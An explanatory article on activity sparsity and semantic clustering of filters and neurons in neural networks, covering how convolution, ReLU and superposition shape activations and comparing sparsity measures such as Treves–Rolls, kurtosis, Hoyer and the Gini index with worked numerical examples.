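# Activity sparsity and semantic clustering of filters in neural networks: what the terms mean and how they are measured

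## What are activity sparsity and semantic clustering of filters?

Activity sparsity and semantic clustering are properties that a layer of a neural network can have. A layer has sparse activity if only a few of its units respond strongly to any one input. It has semantic clustering if its units divide into groups whose members respond to the same human-recognisable concept, such as wheels or dogs. Both terms are used mostly in interpretability research, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for.

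A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final output is right often enough. A unit is an element of a layer that produces a number for each input. The definition of a unit depends on the type of network. The two types relevant here are convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and transformers, which underlie today's language models and many vision models.

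### From an image to one number

In a convolutional network the unit is a filter, a small block of weights that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. Broderick, in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of MIT teaching slides, works through a one-dimensional case. The "image" is a row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the filter is −1 1 −1. Over the first three pixels the sum is (0 × −1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −1. Sliding along one pixel at a time gives eight sums:

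−1 0 −1 0 −2 1 −1 0

This row of results is the filter's feature map. Its only positive value is where a white pixel has a black neighbour on each side, so the filter detects isolated white pixels.

The next step is usually a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The map becomes 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0. Older networks mostly used smooth functions whose outputs could be small but not zero. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, pointed out that the ReLU gives exact zeros, and that about half the units between input and output are at zero even before training, when the weights are random. The number of zeros also depends on the bias, a constant that the layer adds to each sum before the ReLU. With a bias of +1, Broderick's map becomes 0 1 0 1 0 2 0 1, so half the positions are active instead of one in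 eight, with the same filter weights and the same image.

Real images have two dimensions and several colour channels, but the arithmetic is the same. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), the image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours and the filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, which gives a feature map of 28 × 28 values. Six filters give six maps, and each filter in the next layer spans all six. A filter is therefore the set of weights that produces one channel of a layer's output.

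A 28 × 28 map contains 784 numbers per filter per image, so researchers usually reduce each map to a single activation. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi), a method for training sparse networks, averages the map over all positions and counts the filter as active on an image if the average exceeds a threshold. Taking the maximum is the common alternative, and it can give a different result. A map with a single 8 and seven zeros has the same average as a map of eight 1s, but their maxima are 8 and 1. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a strong response to something small, such as a bird's eye, from a faint response everywhere.

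Collapsing the map also discards any sparsity within it. *Sparsely Activated Networks* (Bizopoulos and Koutsouris, 2019) studies this kind of sparsity, measured by how few positions in each map are nonzero. It notes that a ReLU tends to leave dense patches of activity rather than isolated spikes. The number of filters that respond to an image is a different quantity, though both are called sparse activation.

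### Neurons in a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The units people study are mostly the neurons of the feed-forward layers. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) write neuron *i*'s contribution to the layer's output as σ(⟨k_i, x⟩) · v_i, where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and k_i and v_i are the neuron's two lists of weights. The neuron multiplies x by k_i entry by entry and adds up the products (this sum is ⟨k_i, x⟩), applies the ReLU σ, and adds v_i multiplied by the result to the layer's output. The activation σ(⟨k_i, x⟩) is already a single number, so there is no feature map to reduce, and the neuron counts as activated if that number is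 above zero. In T5-Base, a Google language model, x has 768 entries and each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons.

Most recent language models use a different feed-forward layer. As Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, the layer computes two numbers per neuron, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other. The products are often close to zero but not exactly zero, so there is no longer an obvious cut-off for calling a neuron active. Their definition of activation sparsity therefore includes near-zero values as well as zeros.

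### The table of activations

A table with one row per input and one column per unit helps organize these numbers. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, build such a table for image networks, where each cell holds the average of a feature map. For a language model, a row is usually one token in its context, so the table can be long. Li and colleagues had 409,600 rows from 800 stretches of text with 512 tokens each.

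A layer has sparse activity if most entries in its table are at or near zero. One can check this along a row, by counting the units that respond to one input, or down a column, by counting the inputs that one unit responds to. Neuroscientists call the row version population sparseness and the column version lifetime sparseness. In *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*, for instance, the rows would be odours and the columns would be cells.

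If 3% of all cells are nonzero, the average row and the average column are both 3% full, but the two readings can otherwise differ. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and the same three are on for every input while the other 97 are always off. Every row is 3% full, which looks very sparse, yet no unit in the layer distinguishes one input from another. Li and colleagues found that on average only 3.0% of entries were nonzero in T5-Base. Because this average alone could not rule out such a layer, they also checked the columns of the model's first feed-forward layer. A few neurons were on for around half of the tokens, about 93.5% were on for less than a tenth of them, and none was permanently off. Different tokens therefore activate different neurons in that layer, and the other layers looked similar.

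Activity sparsity differs from *weight sparsity*, which means that many of a network's weights are zero, usually because someone has pruned them. *Sparsing Law* (2024) notes that pruning removes the same weights for every input, while the set of active neurons changes from one input to the next. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the words "model" and "ephemeral" for much the same distinction. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. None of the three weights in Broderick's filter is zero, but seven of the eight values in its map are. The filter 0 1 0 has mostly zero weights, but it copies the inner pixels of the image, 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0, so half the values in its map are nonzero.

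A network can have both sparse weights and sparse activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI, and in the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to 1 in 4, which they describe as mild. Making the weights sparser also made activity sparser in the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, so the two kinds of sparsity aren't fully independent in practice. "Activity sparsity" and "activation sparsity" are synonyms, but "sparse network" can refer to sparse weights or sparse activity.

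### Concepts, and three meanings of "clustering"

Measuring sparsity requires only the activation table, but measuring semantic clustering also requires a second table with the same rows. Each column in the second table is a concept, and each cell holds a 1 if the input shows that concept and a 0 if it doesn't. In this literature, a concept is a category that people can name and label in the data. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) uses synthetic images of squares, circles and triangles in red, blue or green, which give 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations such as "red square". For photographs, the concepts may be objects, scenes, parts or textures, or just the classes that the network learned to recognise, as in *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In models of computer code, Gao and colleagues found neurons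 that respond to tokens that follow a single quotation mark, and others that respond to how deeply lists are nested.

Given the two tables, researchers use "semantic clustering" and phrases close to it for at least three properties.

A single filter may specialise in a single concept, but often it does not. Specialisation is judged for one filter, or one column of the activation table, at a time. *Net2Vec* (2018) reports which filter best matched each concept in a long list. When the task was to outline the concept in the image, around 15% of the filters in the first convolutional layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. Sometimes a broader concept connects the matches, as with a filter for animal torsos that helps to pick out sheep, cows and horses.

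Several filters may also share a concept, which is the most literal meaning of "clustering". Varshneya and colleagues divide each layer's filters into equal groups before training, then train the filters in each group to be active in the same regions of an image, hoping that several filters will capture a concept more robustly than one. Filters can also share concepts without being trained to do so. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes three filters with overlapping specialities: one for Persian cats and pugs seen from the front, one for flat-faced animals with large black eyes, and one for grey-brown furry faces with small black eyes. Researchers disagree about whether sharing is desirable. Kasioumis and colleagues consider filters redundant if they become active together on the same concept, and their training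 method is designed to remove them. Huang and colleagues check both whether the filters in a group have the same dominant concept and whether the filters for a given concept are all in one group.

"Clustering" can also refer to layout. Some networks give each unit a position on a grid or sheet, and a spatial term in the training encourages neighbours to be alike. This imitates the brain's cortex, where nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) put the units of a model for video, sound and text on one continuous sheet. Patches selective for faces, scenes or speech formed on it, although the training included no category labels. A version without the spatial term matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well, which suggests the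 term affected where the selective units lie more than whether they exist.

The activation table doesn't record the units' positions, so shuffling its columns changes nothing about specialisation or sharing. *Beyond topography* (2025) first groups units into functional clusters if their activations correlate above a threshold, then measures how far apart they lie on the grid. In an experiment by Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, layout changed modestly while specialisation hardly changed. They trained vision transformers with a penalty on weight differences between grid neighbours. Without the penalty, the 16 units most active for a class lay 10.60 grid steps apart on average, about what a random choice of units would give. At the strongest setting, this distance fell by 6%, to 9.95. The average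 selectivity of single neurons went from 0.234 to 0.236, on a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to one class only.

All three properties concern the columns of the table, but much work clusters the rows instead. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, sorts the activations of one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters, then splits those further into 2,048. Each cluster is a set of inputs that put the layer into a similar state, not a set of neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues work with both columns and rows, since they also group their video clips by the model's responses to look for new categories. In *SINF* (2023), "semantic cluster" means a group of related classes, and the part of the network that goes with each cluster is called a "semantic subgraph".

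"Semantic clustering" has no single standard definition. Depending on the paper, the clusters may contain filters, inputs or classes. If they contain filters, the evidence may be about individual filters, filters that respond alike, or positions on a grid.

### Sparse without clusters, and clustered without sparsity

Sparsity and clustering can each occur alone. Take two imaginary layers, S and D, with four units each, and eight photographs:

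| Image | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| dog 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| dog 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| dog 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| car 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| car 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| car 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| car 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

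Layer S is sparse whether measured across units or across images. Each image activates one unit in four, and each unit is active on two images in eight. But each unit responds to one dog and one car, so no unit specialises in either. No two units respond to the same image.

Whether S1 counts as specialised depends on the list of concepts. If dog 1 is a red setter and car 2 is a red car, S1 may be a good detector of red things, and adding "red" to the labels would make it count as specialised. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their selectivity score, which uses 100 image classes as its concepts and could miss neurons that respond to textures or parts shared by many classes.

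In layer D every unit is active on every image, so there is no sparsity. The units still fall into two groups. D1 and D2 average 8.5 on dogs and 4.5 on cars, and D3 and D4 do the reverse. Something similar happens in trained networks. *Topoformer* (2025) reports a language model whose units, laid out on a grid, show clear regional preferences for sentences about animate or inanimate things. The average pattern of activity was still very similar for both kinds of sentence, and the preferences were small deviations from it.

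## Why would sparse and grouped activity make a network easier to interpret?

Someone reading layer S has to explain only one active unit per photograph, and someone reading layer D can treat four units as two groups. The arguments for sparse and grouped activity start from the fact that there is less to explain. But a short list of active units helps only if each unit means something, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

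### Sparse codes in neuroscience

The case for sparse activity began in neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to make them less redundant while losing little information. A message is redundant to the extent that it leaves its channel's capacity unused. Barlow assumed, for simplicity, that nerve fibres carry noiseless on-or-off impulses and that the code only has to minimise the average number of impulses. The best code then uses few impulses for common inputs and more for rare ones.

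An economical code doesn't necessarily have simple units. Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Suppose both inputs are usually silent and B almost never fires without A. Silence is the most common input, so it gets no impulses. B alone is the rarest, so it gets an impulse in both output fibres. A alone and A with B get one impulse each, in different fibres. As a result, one output fibre copies B, while the other fires whenever exactly one of A and B fires. This second fibre represents a relation between the inputs, so nobody could work out its meaning by testing A or B alone.

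A network doesn't automatically have sparse activity. If the aim is to minimize the number of units rather than the number of impulses, the best code is a distributed one, in which each input activates a combination of units. Ten on-or-off units have enough combinations to represent 1,024 inputs, whereas a code with one unit per input needs 1,024 units. Distributed codes can also be robust, because a concept spread over 50 units mostly survives the loss of one. However, a code can't be both as compact and as robust as possible. The ten-unit code uses every combination, so a single wrong unit turns one input's code into another's.

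Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) decided that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression. The two human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, but the primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably rises on the way into the brain. Barlow now argued against dense distributed codes because they make it hard to count how often each input occurs, which an animal needs to do to learn which sights predict food. In the ten-unit code, each unit is on for 512 of the 1,024 inputs, so the animal can learn little from its activity about how often any one of them occurs. In a simple model, counting R inputs reliably took about R units, while telling them apart took only log₂ R. A person trying to work out what a unit stands for has much the same problem as the animal, and a unit that is active for one thing and little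 else would help both.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested what a preference for sparse activity does to the units. Their algorithm describes an image patch as a sum of learned patterns, each multiplied by an activation aᵢ. It minimises

reconstruction error + λ · Σ S(aᵢ)

where λ sets the weight of the sparseness penalty S. One version of S is the absolute value. The activations (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same length as vectors, but the first pair costs 1 and the second 1.4, so the algorithm favours putting the load on one pattern.

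The algorithm learned 192 patterns from 16 × 16 pixel patches of ten nature photographs. Most of the patterns became small edge-like bars, each with its own position, angle and width, similar to what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to, although nothing in the algorithm specified edges. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds uncorrelated patterns without a sparseness penalty, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch. The kurtosis of the activity, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 20 with the learned patterns. It was 7 with random patterns and the same penalty, so the penalty alone makes activity somewhat sparse even if the patterns are meaningless.

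The argument assumes that natural images are sparse, meaning that a few patterns from a large set are enough to represent any one image. It would fail if the sparsity penalty produced units no more meaningful than those from other methods. The penalty did produce more meaningful units for edges, but Olshausen and Field did not explain the more complex responses of later visual areas, and edges are much simpler than objects such as wheels or dogs.

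Better evidence about higher-level concepts comes from language. In a word intrusion test, people see several words that score high on one dimension of a word representation, plus one that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews two comparisons that used this test. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) raised accuracy from 57% to 71% by recoding word representations sparsely, and Murphy and colleagues (2012) reported 92% for a sparse code against 46% for a dense one. Murphy's two codes predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the sparse code seems to have been easier to read without being more informative. Both results concern sparse recodings of existing data, not sparse activity in a network's own units.

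### Fewer terms in an explanation

Sparse activity also shortens the weighted sum that a unit in the next layer computes, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, because every term with a zero activation drops out. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) compares two models with 128 elements each on images of charts. To reconstruct one image patch, the sparse coding model used 5 elements, while an ordinary convolutional network used all 128. When every element is active, it is harder to tell which ones are responsible for the result.

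This argument holds only if the omitted terms are negligible. Exact zeros are safe to omit, but near-zeros may not be, since 123 products of 0.01 add up to 1.23. A relevant measure is critical sparsity, the largest share of activations that researchers can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance.

The remaining terms must also be understandable. In a 1961 chapter, Barlow speculated that a single active cell might represent everything an animal senses at a given moment, and compared this to a writer who evokes a complex scene in a few words. The writer chooses from about 10,000 words, while Barlow's imagined brain has a million cells, each firing about once a day. One cell can describe a whole scene because there are so many cells to choose from, and an interpreter would first have to learn what each one represents.

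A more serious objection is that a rarely active unit can still have several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show why training might produce such units. The model has one on-or-off neuron and predicts the next token. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has its own correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

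If the neuron fires only for A, the model assigns A a probability of 1 when A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

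Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. Their explanation for this applies to cross-entropy loss, which language models use. With squared error, a neuron with one meaning may do just as well as one with several. With either loss, counting active units doesn't show whether they are interpretable. That requires measuring selectivity or looking at the inputs that activate each unit.

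### More concepts than units

The superposition hypothesis is another explanation for why a unit might respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across units, and that there are more useful concepts than units. It also assumes that each concept is rare in the data. For example, most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head. Under these conditions, a network can do better by giving concepts overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, which means that one active concept looks like slight activity in others.

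Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with two units and three colours. Red is (1, 0), green is (−½, √3/2) and blue is (−½, −√3/2), so the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read off a colour, one multiplies the two activations by that colour's pair of numbers, adds the products and applies a ReLU:

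| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Red read-out | Green read-out | Blue read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single colour is recovered perfectly, because its interference with the other two is −0.5 and the ReLU removes it. Two colours are each recovered at half strength. Three cancel out and produce the same activations as no colour. Mixtures with partial amounts can also produce the same activations. For example, one third of red alone gives (⅓, 0), and so does full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two colours can be present, the two activations always determine the mixture.

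This arrangement is workable when the colours are rare, because they seldom appear together. If each of the three colours appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, compared with half of inputs if each colour appears half the time.

Unit 1 responds to all three colours, so it is confusing to look at alone. A code with three elements, one per colour, would be easy to read, and usually only one element would be active. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, had already studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to find such a code for a trained layer. Each concept is rare in this example, but unit 1 is nonzero for all three colours. Superposition is therefore a reason to look for a sparse code in a larger set of elements, but whether it is also a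 reason to make the original units sparse is much less clear.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in training. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Linear versions, without the ReLU, never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as a conceptual map because real networks also have attention, normalisation and other complications.

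The hypothesis would be wrong for any layer that had no more concepts than units, and the recovery argument would fail if too many concepts were active at once. For on-or-off concepts, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, with suitable directions, d units can handle every combination of up to roughly √d active concepts. For random combinations drawn from n concepts, the limit is nearer d/log n, with high probability. These are growth rates, so they don't give a usable limit for a particular network.

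The directions that represent concepts also have to add together when the concepts appear together. Klindt and colleagues tested this in a vision transformer and found that the activations for an elephant plus those for a pink ball came close to the activations for an image of both. The effect was statistically significant over ten such examples, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The colour example has 1.5 concepts per unit. This ratio can't be counted directly in a trained network because nobody has a full list of its concepts, so *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition. Some newer evidence suggests that the original units are more useful for interpretation than the hypothesis implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the feed-forward neurons of language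 models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. That supports short explanations in terms of neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

### Reading groups instead of channels

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 elements, far more than a person could read. Grouping elements gives a person fewer things to read at first. If 512 filters fell into 20 groups, each with a recognisable concept, a person could start with 20 labels.

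Treating a group of filters as one unit makes a network easier to interpret if the filters are redundant. If two filters both have activations of about a, and the next layer gives them weights w₁ and w₂, their combined contribution is about (w₁ + w₂)a, as if they were a single filter. But filters that share a concept aren't always interchangeable. Activations of 5 and 4 with weights of +1 and −1 contribute 1 in total, but replacing both activations with their average, 4.5, reduces the contribution to 0. In the group of furry-face filters described earlier, the difference between two filters might be what distinguishes a Persian cat from a pug. One can test for this by replacing each activation with its group's average and checking whether the network's output changes. Scores for shared concepts or correlated activity are also useful, but they don't show how later layers use the group.

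Groups can also have structure inside them. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, compares sparse autoencoders of different sizes and finds that the elements of the larger ones cluster around those of the smaller ones. One element for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three when the number of elements rose from 512 to 4,096. One of the three was specific to base64 that decodes into ordinary characters. A label for the whole group would be correct but would miss this distinction. The example concerns autoencoder elements, so it supports grouping filters only indirectly.

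Grouping and sparsity can also conflict. In the sparse coding model of Kim and colleagues, an active element suppresses similar ones, which prevents several elements from representing the same part of an image. Grouping methods, by contrast, are often designed to make similar filters active together. A layer can be both sparse and grouped if only a few groups are active at a time, but it will have more active units than a layer with one unit per concept.

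### Concepts that people don't have

A network might also use concepts that people don't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, or fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. People can name these concepts once they know to look for them. But a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method, based on Fourier transforms, that researchers understood only in retrospect.

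In such cases a unit can have one meaning but appear to have several. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a hypothetical example in which someone who has never heard of entropy studies a unit that tracks it. The unit responds more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the person concludes that it has two unrelated meanings.

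Low agreement with a list of labels is therefore ambiguous, as with unit S1 and the missing label "red". It helps to look at what the unit does as well as what activates it. Bricken and colleagues ask that an interpretation also explain how changing an element's activation affects later layers, and researchers can measure that effect before naming the concept.

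## How is the sparsity of a layer's activity measured?

A sparsity score turns a list of activations into a single number. The list can be a row or a column of the activation table. Of the dozens of scores, five are common in neural network research: the share of zeros, Treves–Rolls sparseness, kurtosis, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. These scores can give very different numbers for the same list. Suppose a layer of four units has activations (3, 1, 0, 0) on some image.

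### Five scores for one list

The share of zeros is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to understand, but it ignores how strong the active units are, so (100, 1, 0, 0) also scores 0.5. A little noise that turns each 0 into 0.001 also drops the score from 0.5 to 0, although the layer's activity has hardly changed. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider a count of zeros completely inappropriate for noisy data.

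The usual fix is to count values at or below a threshold instead. A threshold of 0.5 brings the score back to 0.5, but a threshold of 2 gives 0.75, so the score depends on the threshold the researcher picks. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all four activations by ten lowers the score at a threshold of 2 from 0.75 to 0.5.

Treves–Rolls sparseness comes from neuroscience. It compares the square of the average activation with the average of the squares:

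a = (Σrᵢ / n)² / (Σrᵢ² / n)

Here rᵢ is the activation of unit i and n is the number of units. For (3, 1, 0, 0), the average is 1 and the average square is 2.5, so a = 1²/2.5 = 0.4. If k units are equally active and the rest are at zero, a is k/n. We can therefore read 0.4 as 40% of the layer being active, or 1.6 of the four units, since the weaker unit counts as less than a full one.

The value of a runs from 1/n to 1, and low values mean sparse activity. Three versions of this measure are in use. *Creative destruction*, a simulation of activity on the mammal brain's wiring, uses a itself. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* uses 1 − a, so that high values mean sparse activity. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), which also rescales the range to 0 to 1. This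 causes confusion because all three papers call the result sparseness, yet the same four activations score 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the version.

Kurtosis measures how much of a list's variation comes from a few extreme values:

κ = average of (rᵢ − r̄)⁴ / [average of (rᵢ − r̄)²]²

where r̄ is the average activation. The deviations from the average are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Their fourth powers average 4.5 and their squares average 1.5, so κ = 4.5/2.25 = 2. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some authors subtract 3 to get "reduced kurtosis", the measure in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*. On that version (3, 1, 0, 0) scores −1, even though half its units are silent.

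The main problem with kurtosis is that its maximum grows with the number of units. If one unit out of n is active, κ is n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), which is 2.33 for four units and about 998 for a thousand. Kurtosis also counts deviations both above and below the mean, so a layer with three equally active units and one silent one, (1, 1, 1, 0), scores 2.33, the same as (1, 0, 0, 0).

Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced a measure based on the ratio of two ways of adding up a list:

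H = (√n − Σ|rᵢ| / √Σrᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

The activations in the example sum to 4, and the square root of their summed squares is √10 ≈ 3.16. The ratio is 1.265, so H = (2 − 1.265)/(2 − 1) ≈ 0.74. The measure is 1 exactly when a single unit is active, and 0 exactly when all units have activations of equal size. A list with no zeros can still score high. For example, (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.97. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) notes that the Hoyer measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity.

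For a fixed number of units n, the Hoyer measure and Treves–Rolls sparseness a contain the same information, because the ratio in Hoyer's formula equals √(n·a). They always rank two lists of the same length the same way by sparsity, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

The Gini index is best known as a measure of inequality in wealth. Sort the activations from smallest to largest, and write r₍ₖ₎ for the k-th. Then

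G = 1 − 2 Σ [r₍ₖ₎ / Σrᵢ] · [(n − k + ½) / n]

The first bracket is a unit's share of the total activity, and the second is a weight that decreases from the weakest unit to the strongest. In the example, the activation of 1 has a share of ¼ and a weight of 0.375, and the activation of 3 has a share of ¾ and a weight of 0.125. Each product is 0.09375 and their sum is 0.1875, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625. The index runs from 0, when all activations are equal, to 1 − 1/n, when only one unit is active, so with four units it can't exceed 0.75. Like the Hoyer measure, it can be high even when no unit is silent. For example, the activations (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give 0.72.

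| Measure | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Treves–Rolls, a (low = sparse) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Treves–Rolls, normalised | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Kurtosis | undefined | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Hoyer | 0 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

For (1, 1, 0, 0), where the active units are equally strong, the share of zeros, 1 − a and the Gini index all equal 0.5. For (3, 1, 0, 0), the share of zeros is still 0.5, but 1 − a and the Gini index are higher because they also depend on how unevenly activity is divided between the active units. The normalised Treves–Rolls and Hoyer scores are higher than these three measures in both examples, mostly because they are scaled so that a single active unit scores 1.

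Scores from different measures therefore can't be compared. In a layer of four units, a Hoyer score of 0.74 can come from the activations (3, 1, 0, 0), but a Gini index of 0.75 can come only from a single active unit, the sparsest possible case.

A wide untrained layer, with about half its units at zero after the ReLU, is a useful baseline. If the inputs to the ReLUs follow a normal distribution centered on zero, 1 − a is 0.68, the Hoyer measure is about 0.44, the Gini index is 0.71 and the kurtosis is 5.4. Random weights can therefore produce a Gini index of 0.7, so that value alone doesn't show that a layer is unusually sparse.

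### Six criteria for a good measure

Hurley and Rickard tried to settle which measure is best by writing down how a sparsity score ought to behave. They used six criteria, four of which come from early work on inequality of wealth. Their nicknames treat activation as money:

| Criterion | Change to (3, 1, 0, 0) | Result | Sparsity should | Share of zeros | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
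| (starting point) | | (3, 1, 0, 0) | | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.625 |
| Robin Hood | move some activity from a stronger unit to a weaker one | (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | fall | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Scaling | multiply everything by 10 | (30, 10, 0, 0) | stay the same | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.625 |
| Rising Tide | add 1 to every unit | (4, 2, 1, 1) | fall | 0 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cloning | add an exact copy of the layer | (3, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0) | stay the same | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.625 |
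| Bill Gates | make one unit far stronger | (20, 1, 0, 0) | rise | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Babies | add a silent unit | (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | rise | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Of the 15 measures that Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure failed only cloning. The number of zeros met only scaling and babies, but dividing it by the number of units, as most people do, makes it meet cloning as well. The share of zeros falls in the Rising Tide row only because the example contains zeros. For (1, 3, 5), the share is 0, and adding a constant doesn't change it.

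Kurtosis did worse than its popularity would suggest. Hurley and Rickard used a version that doesn't subtract the mean, Σrᵢ⁴/(Σrᵢ²)², which gives 0.82 for (3, 1, 0, 0). It also gives 0.82 for (3, 1) alone or followed by a thousand zeros, because silent units don't affect it. The score can also rise when activity becomes more even, although a sparsity measure should then fall. For example, moving 0.01 from the middle unit of (0.3, 1, 2) to the weakest raises it slightly, from 0.656 to 0.659.

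They also tested the measures on lists of random zeros and ones. Kurtosis hardly changed until the lists were nearly all zeros, then rose sharply, because it equals 1/k when k units are equally active. In a layer of 1,000 units, going from 500 equally active units to 100 raises kurtosis only from 0.002 to 0.01, but raises the Gini index from 0.5 to 0.9.

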